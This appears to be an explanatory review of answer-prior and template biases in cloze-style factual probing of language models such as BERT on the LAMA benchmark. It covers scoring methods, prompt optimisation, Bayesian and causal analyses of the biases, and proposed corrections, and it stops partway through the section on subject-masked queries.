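# Answer and Template Biases When Prompts Are Used to Test What Language Models Know, and Attempts to Correct Them

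## How fill-in-the-blank prompts test a model's knowledge

A language model learns to assign probabilities to words by training on a large amount of text, and it also learns facts from that text. To test which facts it has learned, researchers give it a sentence with a blank, such as "The official language of Sorengo is ___" (Sorengo is a municipality in Italian-speaking Switzerland), and check whether the word it gives the highest probability is correct. They repeat this for thousands of facts and use the share of correct answers as a measure of the model's knowledge.

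Fill-in-the-blank prompts can give a misleading measure of what a model knows. BERT-base, a small model that Google released in 2018, completes "Albanians is affiliated with the ___ religion" with "Christian", but the answer key has "Muslim". (The grammar is odd because testers insert different names into a fixed sentence pattern.) Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, replaced the subject with a meaningless token, and "Christian" still ranked first, with a probability near 90 percent. So the pattern accounts for much of the answer, and the subject may have no effect on it. The model may still have the fact, since a correction described in a later section changes its answer to "Muslim". This tendency to favour certain answers regardless of the subject is called object likelihood bias.

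A prompt's wording causes a second distortion. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) queried BERT about DirectX, a Microsoft product. BERT completed "DirectX is developed by ___" with "Intel", but completed "DirectX is created by ___" with "Microsoft", by a narrow margin. Such disagreement between prompts that mean the same thing is called template prior bias, after one proposed cause, which is that some wordings are much more common than others in the model's training text. The two biases are hard to tell apart in a single case. Xu and colleagues found that BERT-base also gives "Intel" as the developer of iChat (Apple) and of Digital Negative (Adobe), so the DirectX error may come from a preference for "Intel" triggered by the words "is developed by".

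### Fact triples, templates and LAMA

Each test item starts as a fact triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Sorengo, official language, Italian). A template is a sentence that expresses the relation, with slots for the subject and the object. The tester fills in the subject, leaves the object slot empty, and takes the model's prediction for that slot as its answer.

Most research on these biases uses the LAMA ("LAnguage Model Analysis") benchmark, which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* They took 41 relations from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, sampled at most 1,000 facts for each, for a total of 34,039, and wrote one template per relation by hand. LAMA also has smaller parts made up of common-sense statements and rewritten quiz questions, but later researchers usually use the name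 for the Wikidata part alone.

Every object in LAMA is a single token, meaning one item in the model's vocabulary of words and word pieces. Petroni and colleagues set this limit because generating longer answers involves extra settings that would make the measurement less clear. They also had all the models they compared choose from the same set of about 21,000 tokens, since a model with a larger vocabulary has more wrong answers to rank below the right one.

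### How a model fills the blank

BERT is a masked language model, trained to predict hidden tokens in a text from the words on both sides. A test query looks much like a training example because the tester puts the model's masking token in the object slot. The network computes a vector for that position, and an output layer converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

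A left-to-right model such as GPT predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so the tester feeds in the sentence up to the gap and reads off the probabilities for the next token. This works for "Dante was born in ___". It works badly for LAMA's citizenship template, "X is ___ citizen", because the model never receives the word "citizen", and it fails altogether for "___ released the DirectX", which has no text before the gap. In principle, one can recover the probability of a word in mid-sentence by Bayes' theorem, but Jiang and colleagues judged the calculation intractable and tested only masked models. In *GPT Understands, Too*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem by putting the object last in their own prompts whenever they tested a left-to-right model.

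### Precision at 1, typed and untyped

Precision at 1, or P@1, is the share of facts for which the model's top-ranked answer is the correct object. LAMA's score is the average P@1 across its 41 relations, so a relation with few facts counts as much as one with 1,000. When a subject has several correct objects, such as a country with several neighbours, Petroni and colleagues remove all the correct objects except the one being tested from the ranking before they calculate P@1.

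By this measure, BERT-base scores 31.1 percent and the larger BERT-large scores 32.3 percent. Jiang and colleagues point out that always giving the most common object of each relation, regardless of the subject, already scores 22.0 percent. The scores behind these averages also vary widely by relation. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) report in *AutoPrompt* that the hand-written templates score 72.16 percent on native language and 0.63 percent on profession.

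All these figures come from untyped querying, in which the model may answer with any token in the vocabulary. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, proposed typed querying instead, where it may choose only among answers of the right kind. With s for the subject, t for the template, V for the vocabulary and C for the list of candidates, the two rules are:

- untyped: answer = the w in V with the highest P(w | s, t)
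- typed: answer = the c in C with the highest P(c | s, t)

The candidate set C contains every object that occurs in the relation's test facts. For the LAMA query "The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in ___", BERT-large ranks "Manila" first, "Philippines" second and "February" third. The relation is country of origin, so "Manila" counts as wrong. If only countries are allowed as answers, the same probabilities put "Philippines" first, which is correct.

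Kassner and colleagues argue that untyped scores depend on knowledge and on other factors, such as whether the template makes clear what kind of word belongs in the blank. For "X was born in ___", English BERT-base predicts cities, while multilingual BERT predicts years. Their method also handles answers of more than one token by using several blanks and averaging the log probabilities. On such answers, multilingual BERT's mean P@1 across 53 languages was 0.17 typed and 0.03 untyped.

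Typed and untyped scores are therefore not comparable, even for the same model on the same facts. BERT-base with LAMA's own templates scores 31.1 untyped, 37.1 typed in Xu and colleagues' study, and 39.6 typed in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?* (Dufter, Kassner and Schütze, 2021). The two typed scores also differ; the studies used different candidate lists, and Dufter and colleagues allowed multi-token objects. A reader who compares 31.1 from one paper with 39.6 from another might credit a new method with a gain that comes entirely from the scoring.

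Dufter and colleagues split the task into finding the right kind of answer and ranking the answers of that kind. Typed querying does the first step for the model, so it tests only the second. They ran the same test with fastText, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector, by picking the candidate whose vector was closest to the subject's. This scored 41.2, slightly above BERT-base, although the method receives no information about the relation. It needed a vocabulary of a million tokens to do so, and scored only 26.9 with BERT's own vocabulary. A good typed score may therefore reflect little more than which names tend to appear together in text.

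Nor does typed querying remove object likelihood bias. "Christian" is an answer of the right kind, and Xu and colleagues used typed querying throughout.

### Other ways of making prompts

LAMA's templates came from the intuition of the people who wrote them, and researchers soon looked for better ones.

Jiang and colleagues collected their templates in an archive called LPAQA. They took some from Wikipedia by finding sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact and keeping the words that connect them. They made others by translating a template into German and back. AutoPrompt, the method of Shin and colleagues, starts with a row of placeholders after the subject and repeatedly replaces one with whichever token most raises the probability of the correct objects. The resulting templates are seldom grammatical English. For the position a sportsman plays, it produced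 "X ediatric striker ice baseman defensive ___".

The remaining methods optimize vectors instead of choosing words. A model converts each input token into a vector, so these methods can adjust vectors directly until the right answers become more likely, while keeping the model's own weights frozen. OptiPrompt, from Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, uses five or ten vectors per relation, or starts with the vectors for the words of the hand-written template. P-tuning, from Liu and colleagues, is similar but produces the vectors with a small auxiliary network. Prefix-tuning puts learned vectors in front of the input at every layer of the model. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, designed it for generating text, and later researchers added such prefixes to LAMA's templates.

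The table shows four of these prompts for the relation "country of citizenship", along with BERT-base's scores over all of LAMA. The untyped scores come from Zhong and colleagues, and the typed scores come from Xu and colleagues, who report two slightly different values for OptiPrompt.

| Prompt | Example | Untyped P@1 | Typed P@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, hand-written | X is ___ citizen | 31.1 | 37.1 |
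| LPAQA, mined or paraphrased | X is a citizen of ___ | 34.1 | 38.1 |
| AutoPrompt | X m³ badminton pieces internationally representing ___ | 42.2 | 43.9 |
| OptiPrompt | X, five learned vectors, ___ | 47.6 | 49.4 or 49.7 |

OptiPrompt's lead over the hand-written templates shrinks from 16.5 points to about 12.5 when the model chooses from a list of answers. The learned prompts probably help partly by steering the model toward the right kind of answer.

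Some of the rest may come from the training facts. LPAQA uses a separate set of facts to mine templates from Wikipedia and to rank or weight the candidates, while AutoPrompt and the vector methods fit the prompt itself to hundreds of facts per relation. None of these facts appear in the test, and Shin and colleagues barred AutoPrompt's search from using proper nouns or training answers as prompt tokens, but a prompt can still pick up which answers are common. Xu and colleagues note that more than 70 percent of LAMA's answers for the musical genre relation are "jazz", and AutoPrompt raised BERT-base's score on that relation from 0.75 to 55.42.

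Zhong and colleagues tested this suspicion. They fitted a simple word-counting classifier, without a language model, to the training facts, and it scored 24.6 on LAMA. It scored 59.6 on the relation "member of", where it had learned, for example, to answer "FIFA" for anything with "football" in its name. They also optimised prompts for a network built like BERT but with random weights, which cannot hold any facts, and it still gave a fair number of correct answers.

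### What a score is taken to mean

All this matters more because researchers use P@1 to measure how much a model knows, not only to rank prompts. Petroni and colleagues define a model as knowing a fact if it predicts the object correctly. They call the score a lower bound because a poorly suited template may miss a fact that the model knows. On this reading, a prompt that scores higher reveals knowledge that earlier prompts missed. Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested. Liu and colleagues concluded the same about MegatronLM, a model with 11 billion parameters, after P-tuning raised its score on a subset of LAMA from 23.1 to 64.2 without changing its weights.

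The lower-bound argument covers only one kind of error, in which the model holds a fact but the template misses it. It doesn't cover right answers given for the wrong reason, and Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, found many cases that look like this. For the relation "work location", BERT-large scored 11.01 with the template "X used to work in ___" and 40.25 with "X was born in ___". The second template may draw on some real information about the subject, since people often work where they were born, but it is about the wrong fact and still scored nearly four times as high. Cao and colleagues conclude that P@1 on LAMA measures how well the answers a prompt tends to produce happen to fit the answers in the test set. They support this with a balanced test set, in which every answer is correct equally often.

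The survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) does not settle why optimised prompts score higher. They may resemble the model's training text, which would be a legitimate reason, or they may overfit the distribution of the facts. Xu and colleagues are more hopeful about the models than Cao and colleagues are, and hold that the models could still serve as knowledge bases if testers correct for the bias.

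LAMA and the models it tested are now old. BERT-base has 110 million parameters, and the newest model that Xu and colleagues tested was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, from 2023. Assistants in 2026 answer questions in prose, so tests of their factual knowledge usually ask a question directly and grade the reply, or offer a set of options. The older work is still of interest because a single blank lets researchers see the probability of every possible answer, including those the model did not give.

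### The names of the biases

Papers use different terms for these biases. Cao and colleagues called BERT's predictions "prompt-biased", while Xu and colleagues used "prompt bias" only for a preference among answers that appears when the query names no subject. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, called that preference "object bias", a better name because it is objects that are treated unevenly. The current terms, "object likelihood" and "template prior", come from *UniArk* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) and are based on splitting the probability of a fact into factors. Object likelihood, also called the answer prior, is the probability of an answer given the template alone. Yang and colleagues equate an uneven object likelihood with Wang and colleagues' object bias. The template prior is the probability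 of the template itself, and they trace the inconsistency between paraphrases to it.

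## Where the two biases appear in the probabilities

Yang and colleagues take the names of the two biases from a derivation that starts with P(s,o|r), the probability of a subject and an object given a relation. For the relation "official language", one possible pair is Sorengo and Italian, and another is Sorengo and Portuguese.

Writers can express a relation in many ways, so the probability of a pair is a sum over all the templates t that express r. Each template contributes the probability of the pair within that template, multiplied by the probability of the template itself:

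- P(s,o|r) = Σ P(s,o|t) P(t), summed over t

The probability of two things together equals the probability of one of them times the probability of the other given the first. Taking the subject first gives the upper line below, and taking the object first gives the lower one:

- P(s,o|r) = Σ P(o|s,t) P(s|t) P(t)
- P(s,o|r) = Σ P(s|o,t) P(o|t) P(t)

A fill-in-the-blank test measures P(o|s,t), the probability of the answer given the subject and the template. Object likelihood bias is named after P(o|t), the answer prior, and template prior bias after P(t). Yang and colleagues argue that pre-training teaches a model the whole product, while a tester wants only P(o|s,t). They call the other factors "biased objectives" and try to even them out.

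The algebra holds if P(t) means a template's share of all sentences that express r. It also requires each template to express only one relation, because Yang and colleagues drop r from the right-hand side. Some templates express more than one. Testers use "X is located in Y" for both country and continent, so its answer prior mixes countries with continents, and part of its apparent bias is ordinary ambiguity.

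A bigger gap is that the answer prior never appears in the same line as P(o|s,t). Yang and colleagues treat subjects and objects as interchangeable, since one can reverse a relation (London is the capital of the United Kingdom, whose capital is London). In a single query they are not interchangeable, and Bayes' rule gives the missing link:

- P(o|s,t) = P(s|o,t) P(o|t) / P(s|t)

So the answer prior is a factor inside the number that the tester reads. If P(o|t) is very high for "Christian", then "Christian" starts with a large advantage for every subject. (Statisticians would call P(o|t) a prior and P(s|o,t) a likelihood, which makes "object likelihood" an unfortunate name.)

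### What the template prior can change

Any LAMA query uses one template and one subject, so P(s|t) and P(t) are the same for every candidate answer. Multiplying by them scales all the scores equally, so the factor P(t) does not change the order of the answers, however common the template was in the training text.

If a tester added up the whole sum, P(t) would give common templates more weight. That weighting is correct because it is how the separate templates combine into P(s,o|r), so the formula gives no reason to call P(t) a bias.

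In practice, researchers measure template prior bias as inconsistency, by counting how often a model gives the same answer to paraphrased templates. This count does not use P(t). Two equally common templates can still lead to different answers, since P(o|s,t) may differ between them.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a model is trained more on common templates, so it learns to predict facts well in those wordings and less well in others. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they offer no counts from training text to support it.

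### Does template frequency cause the inconsistency?

Some sentence patterns are much more common than others. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) checks the patterns that OLMo, a model with public training data, repeats in its output against a 10-billion-token sample of that data. Three quarters of the patterns occur in the training data, and their median frequency rank is about 338, compared with 9,651 for other sequences. The comparison does not test factual knowledge.

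It is harder to test whether common wordings work better. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) searched the training data of Meta's OPT model for 108 prompts that ask for the topic of a news article, and found only nine. They used perplexity instead, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability, and assumed that more common wordings would have lower perplexity. On the news task, accuracy fell as perplexity rose, with a correlation of −0.77 in the largest OPT model. On film reviews and offensive tweets, the correlation was weak and positive. Perplexity also rises when a sentence is awkward or confusing, so even the strong correlation doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

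*Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. et al., 2026) comes closer to an experiment. The researchers had a model rewrite school maths problems in more common and in rarer words, and kept the pairs that three annotators judged to have the same meaning. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.54 percent of the problems in common wording and 63.55 percent in rare wording. But the word frequencies came from general word lists. The instructions for the rare versions also asked for "more complex words", so those versions may simply have been harder to read. Solving a maths problem is also a different task from recalling a fact.

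Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) give the most direct evidence on facts in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*. They had access to BERT's training text (English Wikipedia and a collection of books), so they could compare sentences that appear there word for word with paraphrases of the same fact that don't. By their estimate, the presence of the exact sentence made BERT-base 2.95 percentage points more likely to give the fact's object. The effect varied widely between types of fact. Across 25 versions of BERT that started from different random weights, it averaged 42 points for religion and about zero for the developer of a product. These figures concern memorisation of particular sentences, which is not quite the same as the frequency of a template across all subjects. They also rest on the assumption that no unmeasured factor affects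 both the text and the predictions.

Inconsistency can arise without any difference in frequency. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained very small language models on artificial sequences that combined 100 facts with ten templates, all about equally common, and varied how many templates each fact appeared in. When a fact appeared in only one or two templates, the models recalled it almost perfectly in those. In two of the three setups, they largely failed to recall it in the other templates, even with longer training. In the third, where facts always occupied the same positions in the sentence, the models were only slightly slower to learn.

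By this account, a model is inconsistent because it has learned the fact together with its wording. Rarely mentioned facts would then be most prone to inconsistency, since they have had the fewest chances to appear in different wordings. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that the frequency of a fact in OLMo's training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it, although this finding is about facts rather than templates.

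Bad grammar is another possible cause. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) hypothesizes that models attend to fluency before facts, so that clumsy sentences made by inserting names into fixed templates disrupt their predictions. Yang and colleagues similarly acknowledge that models do better with "works as a/an" than with "works as".

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, examined the internal representations of models with up to 4 billion parameters. The representations of two prompts with the same meaning moved further apart from layer to layer, and the template usually affected the output scores more than the question did. When Liu and Chu forced the two representations to be equal at one layer, the outputs became more alike. This is not very surprising, since the later layers then receive little information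 that distinguishes the prompts. The results help explain how a difference in wording reaches the output, but not why training leaves the model so sensitive to it.

Unequal frequency may well be one cause of inconsistency, but none of this work shows that it is the main cause. "Template prior bias" is best read as a name for the inconsistency itself.

### What the subject adds

The case for a correction is clearer with object likelihood bias. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives:

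- P(o|s,t) / P(o|t) = P(s|o,t) / P(s|t)

The left side is the factor by which an answer becomes more probable once the model sees the subject. A value of 1 means the subject makes no difference to that answer. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information between subject and answer within the template, a standard measure of how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict. Ranking answers by the ratio or its logarithm therefore ranks them by what the subject adds.

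Whether that ranking gives the most correct answers depends on the test. Statisticians call the general rule for such cases the correction for label shift or prior shift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) uses a disease outbreak as an example. A program learned in ordinary times to diagnose patients from their symptoms. During an outbreak, the disease causes the same symptoms but more people have it, so the program should diagnose it more readily.

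In a knowledge test, the answer takes the place of the disease and the subject takes the place of the symptoms. Let q(o) be the share of test facts whose correct answer is o. Assume that the test subjects for each answer are typical of the subjects that go with that answer in the model's training text, so that P(s|o,t) is unchanged. By Bayes' rule, the probability that o is correct for a test subject s is then proportional to P(s|o,t) q(o). From the equation above, P(s|o,t) equals P(s|t) P(o|s,t) / P(o|t). P(s|t) is the same for every answer and drops out, which leaves:

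- score(o) = P(o|s,t) q(o) / P(o|t)

Choosing the answer with the highest score gives the most correct answers on average. On a balanced test set, q(o) is the same for every answer and does not affect the ranking, so the best rule is to divide by the answer prior, P(o|t). If the test answers follow the prior exactly, q(o) cancels P(o|t), and it is best to keep the model's answers unchanged.

### A worked example

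Suppose a relation has three possible answers and the model gives the probabilities in the first two columns below. The numbers are made up, though the prior resembles BERT-base's for religion. The last two columns are the scores for two tests, scaled to add up to 1.

| Answer | Prior P(o\|t) | With subject P(o\|s,t) | Ratio | Score if q is uniform | Score if q is 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
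| Christian | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Muslim | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5.00 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The uncorrected model answers "Christian", even though adding the subject to the prompt makes "Christian" less likely and "Muslim" five times more likely. "Muslim" is the better answer on the balanced test, where it would be right for about 74 percent of subjects with these probabilities. Dividing by the prior on the unbalanced test would reduce accuracy on such subjects from 70 percent to 25 percent, because "Christian" is the better answer there.

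The best answer changes when Christian answers are about 6.4 times as common in the test as Muslim ones (5.00 divided by 0.78). Real test sets can have ratios above or below this. Xu and colleagues found that the answers a template favours tend to be the more common ones in LAMA, so removing the preference can lower scores there even if it makes the test a better measure of knowledge.

The rule also needs accurate probabilities, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) warns that classifiers are often over-confident and need calibration first. Errors are especially harmful when the prior is small. Suppose a fourth answer has a prior of 0.0001 and a probability of 0.001 given the subject. Its ratio is 10, so it beats "Muslim" on a balanced test despite its low probability. If the true prior were 0.0005, the ratio would be only 2, so an error of 0.0004 in the prior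 is enough to change the winner.

Testers also do not observe the prior directly. A subject-masked query replaces the subject's name with a meaningless token, and the resulting probabilities may not match the average of the model's answers over real subjects. The assumption about typical subjects may also fail because test makers take names from a database that includes many obscure people and places, while training text mentions famous ones far more often.

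Finally, someone has to know q. A tester can count the answers in the answer key, but this adds information that did not come from the model. Sipka and colleagues review methods that estimate q from a batch of unlabelled test items. Neither approach works for a person who asks a single question, because they have no answer key or batch.

### Is an uneven prior an error?

Yang and colleagues treat an even prior as the ideal, so they define the bias as any difference in P(o|t) between candidate answers. They expect a model to score close to zero when the query names no subject. Wang and colleagues likewise count it as bias if a model gives "French" a higher probability than "English" as the native language of an unspecified person.

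But a model that knew every fact would usually have an uneven prior. If its probabilities are coherent, the prior is the average of its answers over all subjects:

- P(o|t) = Σ P(o|s,t) P(s|t), summed over s

Suppose 100 subjects are equally common in text, and 90 are Christian, 5 are Muslim and 5 are something else. A model that has learned all 100 facts gives probability 1 to the right religion each time, so its prior, the average of those answers, is 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. An even prior would be inconsistent with these correct answers. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) measures bias as 1 − H/H_max, where H is the entropy of the prior (a measure of how spread out it is) and H_max is the entropy of an even one. This perfect model would score 0.64, where 0 means no bias. Its prior would also do no harm, since the wrong answers have probability 0 whether or not they are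 divided by the prior.

So the prior makes a difference only when the model is unsure about the subject, and then it often helps. Elazar and colleagues give the example of guessing that Enrico Fermi was born in Rome because his name sounds Italian. They say a good model should make such educated guesses about facts that were not in its training text. But if a fact was in the training text, they take reliance on a shortcut as a sign that the model failed to learn it properly. This matters for LAMA because its facts come from sources that overlap heavily with BERT's training text.

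They also traced part of the answer prior to that text. Being the most common object with a given pattern, rather than the second most common, made an answer 12.42 points more likely to be BERT-base's prediction. This is evidence that the model has learned real regularities in the text, but those regularities may not match the world, because writers mention some people and places much more than others.

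A model can also answer from a base rate without knowing the particular fact. It may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because many people in its training text were born there, even though it has no information about Adam Doe. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* and argue that tests should separate recall from guessing. They examined 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL because it answers them correctly. They judged that the model probably relied on shortcuts for 510 of them, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for it to have memorised.

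Their experiments also suggest that the difference is more than a matter of definition, since recall of memorised facts depended heavily on the models' middle layers, while guesses and shortcuts depended more on late layers at the end of the prompt.

An even prior therefore makes sense as a scoring convention for testing whether a model has learned particular facts, because on a balanced test set the model gains nothing by always giving a popular answer. It is much harder to defend as a goal for the model itself. A model that treats all religions as equally likely for an unknown person has lost information, and its guesses will be less accurate wherever the real answers are unbalanced. An uneven prior is a fault if it doesn't match the base rates or if it overrides a fact the model has learned, but neither problem can be detected from the prior alone.

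### A causal graph of the test

The calculations so far concern one answer at a time. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, instead ask how much of the difference between two models' scores is due to the models. They answer with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects.

The effect they want to measure runs from the model M to its score E. Between the two is the predictor I, which is the model combined with a particular prompt P. But the model and the prompt also have a common cause in people's habits of expression, which the graph represents as the linguistic distribution L. These habits shape the training corpus C, and through it the model. They also shape the prompt that the tester happens to write:

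- M ← C ← L → P → I → E

This is a back-door path, a link between the model and its score that is not an effect of the model on the score. A model may do well because its training text resembles the tester's way of writing, and a different prompt might favour another model. The concern also applies to newer models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews an evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the prompts changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

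A similar path, M ← C ← L → X → E, runs through the subjects' names, where X is the facts as the tester words them. For example, BERT-large gives "Washington" as the capital of "the U.S." but "Chicago" as the capital of "America".

The source of the facts can also affect the scores. Much of BERT's training text came from Wikipedia, which overlaps heavily with LAMA, while GPT-2's training text excludes Wikipedia. To measure this effect, Cao and colleagues trained both models further on Wikipedia sentences that state LAMA's facts. BERT-large's score rose from 39.08 to 42.51 and GPT-2-medium's from 22.60 to 33.12, narrowing the gap between them from 16.5 points to 9.4.

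To block the back-door paths, they propose an adjustment:

- P(E | do(M=m), R=r) = Σ P(p,x) P(E | m,r,p,x), summed over prompts p and worded facts x

The expression do(M=m) means that the tester sets the model to m and leaves everything else unchanged. To apply the formula in practice, the tester scores the model with many prompts and many names for each subject, then averages the results with the weights P(p,x). Nobody knows how often people use each combination of prompt and name, so Cao and colleagues weight them all equally and estimate the average from a random sample. This made their rankings of models much more stable.

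The weights given to templates can decide which model scores higher. Suppose model A scores 60 with one template and 20 with another, while model B scores 45 with both. With equal weights, B wins by 45 to 40. If the templates are weighted by use and people use the first one nine times out of ten, A wins by 56 to 45. The result under equal weights also depends on who drew up the list of templates, since five near-copies of one template count five times. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and say they offer a correction under stated assumptions, not a universally correct test.

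The averaging does less to reduce the effect of training on Wikipedia, because it varies the prompts and the names but still uses the facts in LAMA. That effect is a legitimate advantage if the comparison is meant to show which trained model knows more, but a bias if it is meant to show which design learns better. Cao and colleagues say that evaluators need to decide whether they are testing the architecture, the corpus or both.

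### What each theory recommends

Based on their decomposition, Yang and colleagues train the model towards an even answer prior and combine its predictions over several versions of each prompt. The causal graph leads to a change in the evaluation instead, in which the tester reports an average over prompts and names and the model's biases remain. The label-shift rule also leaves the model unchanged, but it changes individual answers and requires the tester to specify the expected mix of answers.

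Averaging over templates cannot replace dividing by the prior. The causal graph does not represent the answer prior separately, and if every template favours "Christian", the average will too. Averaging does help with preferences specific to one wording. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* gives an example from the relation "instance of". With no subject in the query, the template "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements" gives "science" a probability of 52.79 percent, while the average over all the relation's templates is 8.30 percent. A relation's base rate cannot depend on the template's wording, so even someone who defends uneven priors should count most of the difference as an error.

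Dividing by the prior may not make paraphrases agree. It removes the differences in P(o|t), but P(s|o,t) can also vary with the wording, as it would if the model had learned a fact in only one kind of sentence. Someone who wants to know whether a model holds a particular fact therefore has reason to divide each template's probabilities by that template's own prior and then combine the results across templates.

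## What models answer when the subject is removed

Researchers estimate the answer prior, P(o|t), with subject-masked queries. In 2021, Cao and colleagues masked both the subject and the object in queries to BERT-large, which turns "Steve Jobs was born in ___" into "___ was born in ___", and read the probabilities at the second blank. The input contains only the template, so any preference for one city over another comes from the template and the model's training.

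Later researchers kept the idea but changed the details. Xu and colleagues used typed querying. Wang and colleagues replaced each token of the subject's name with a masking token, so their estimate of the prior can vary with the length of the name. Llama 2 has no masking token, so Xu and colleagues gave it "N/A" as the subject. They also had to reword templates that continue after the blank, changing "X plays in ___ position" to "X plays in the position of ___", for example. Saynova and colleagues, who worked with GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, replaced the subject with an ordinary word, so "Tokyo is the capital city of ___" became "It is the capital city of ___".

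### How uneven the prior is

Xu and colleagues take an even spread over the candidate answers as the ideal and measure how far the prior departs from it. Their measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares both distributions with their average:

- JS(P, U) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(U ‖ M), with M = ½ (P + U)

P is the model's prior, U is the even distribution, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The result is 0 for an even prior and grows as the prior concentrates on fewer answers.

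They averaged this over LAMA's 41 relations for four kinds of prompt and three models. The hand-written and LPAQA prompts gave similar values, while AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt gave higher ones, up to about 0.6 for OptiPrompt. BERT-large had a more uneven prior than BERT-base, especially with the hand-written and LPAQA prompts. RoBERTa-large, a model built like BERT but trained for longer on more text, stayed between 0.55 and 0.58 with every kind of prompt, so the differences between prompts appeared mostly in the BERT models.

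If the logarithms are to base 2, a prior spread evenly over a fifth of the candidates, with nothing for the rest, would have a divergence of about 0.6. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 0.6 would mean a prior spread evenly over about one candidate in twenty. Whether that is alarming depends on the relation. Writers mostly mention a small share of the world's cities, so even an accurate prior for place of birth would have a divergence well above 0. An average over 41 relations hides such differences between relations, since it combines short lists of religions with long lists of cities.

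Wang and colleagues measured entropy instead, which is higher when a distribution is more even. They took only the ten highest-scoring answers and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. They give the maximum, for ten equally probable answers, as 2.305, which is close to the natural logarithm of ten. Their printed formula has base-2 logarithms, which would make the maximum 3.32, so the figures must use natural ones. The table shows their results for LAMA and a correlation that the next part of this section explains.

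| Prompt | Entropy of the top ten answers | Rank correlation, all facts | Rank correlation, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 2.077 | 0.260 | 0.258 |
| Prefix-tuning | 2.002 | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| AutoPrompt | 1.901 | 0.380 | 0.416 |
| P-tuning | 1.754 | 0.432 | 0.479 |

For BERT-base, an entropy of 2.077 corresponds to about eight equally probable answers, and 1.754 to fewer than six. RoBERTa-base had lower entropies, 1.972 with the hand-written prompts and 1.655 with P-tuning. Prefix-tuning is closest to the hand-written prompts, perhaps because it keeps the hand-written template and only adds vectors to it, which Wang and colleagues think limits how much bias it can learn.

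The hand-written prompts look fairly even by this measure, but the template for which BERT-base gives "Christian" almost 90 percent is an extreme case. If nine other answers shared the remaining 10 percent equally, its entropy would be only 0.55. The measure also ignores every answer below tenth place, so a prior that gave ten cities 10 percent each and every other city nothing would reach the maximum entropy, although Xu and colleagues would count it as heavily biased.

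### Does the prior shape the answers?

Even a model that knows every fact can have an uneven prior, so these figures don't show that the prior does any harm. Showing harm requires comparing the prior with the model's answers when the prompt includes the subject.

Cao and colleagues compared the distribution of BERT-large's answers when the subject is removed with the overall distribution of its predictions on their balanced test set. The correlation was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations for hand-written, mined and AutoPrompt templates alike. Because the test set was balanced, a model that knew all the facts in it would give every answer equally often, and its predictions would not follow the distribution it gives without a subject. On LAMA, the two distributions could correlate just because the same answers are common in both the training text and the test.

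Cao and colleagues call the model's behaviour "guided guessing", in which the template determines which answers are favoured and the subject has a moderate influence on the choice. This goes somewhat further than the evidence, because the correlation is about the overall mix of predictions and not about single facts. BERT could also answer with any kind of word, so some of the correlation may only mean that both distributions favour cities over verbs. The relations with low correlations fit this reading, since Cao and colleagues attribute most of them to subjects that indicate what kind of answer to give.

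For each fact, Wang and colleagues recorded the correct answer's rank in the model's list with the subject present and with the subject masked, then correlated the two ranks. The correlation was 0.260 for hand-written prompts and 0.432 for P-tuning. For the three kinds of tuned prompt, it was higher when they kept only the facts the model got wrong, and they conclude that the prior causes some of the errors. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison and found a higher correlation on wrong answers for hand-written prompts as well.

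The conclusion may be right, but the correlations can't establish it. An unusual word is likely to rank low in both lists even if neither ranking influences the other. Leaving out the facts the model gets right can also raise the correlation by itself, because the correct answers to those facts have rank 1 with the subject present, whatever their rank without it. The tuned prompts have more of these facts to leave out. A better test is to remove the prior's influence and see whether the answer changes, as it did for "Albanians".

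Yang and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the counterfactual hitting rate, which is the model's accuracy when the query has no subject. They also report the KL divergence between the model's answers with and without the subject, which measures how much the subject changes those answers. The table gives both measures for BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. Adapters are small trainable layers added to a model whose own weights stay fixed, while full fine-tuning changes those weights.

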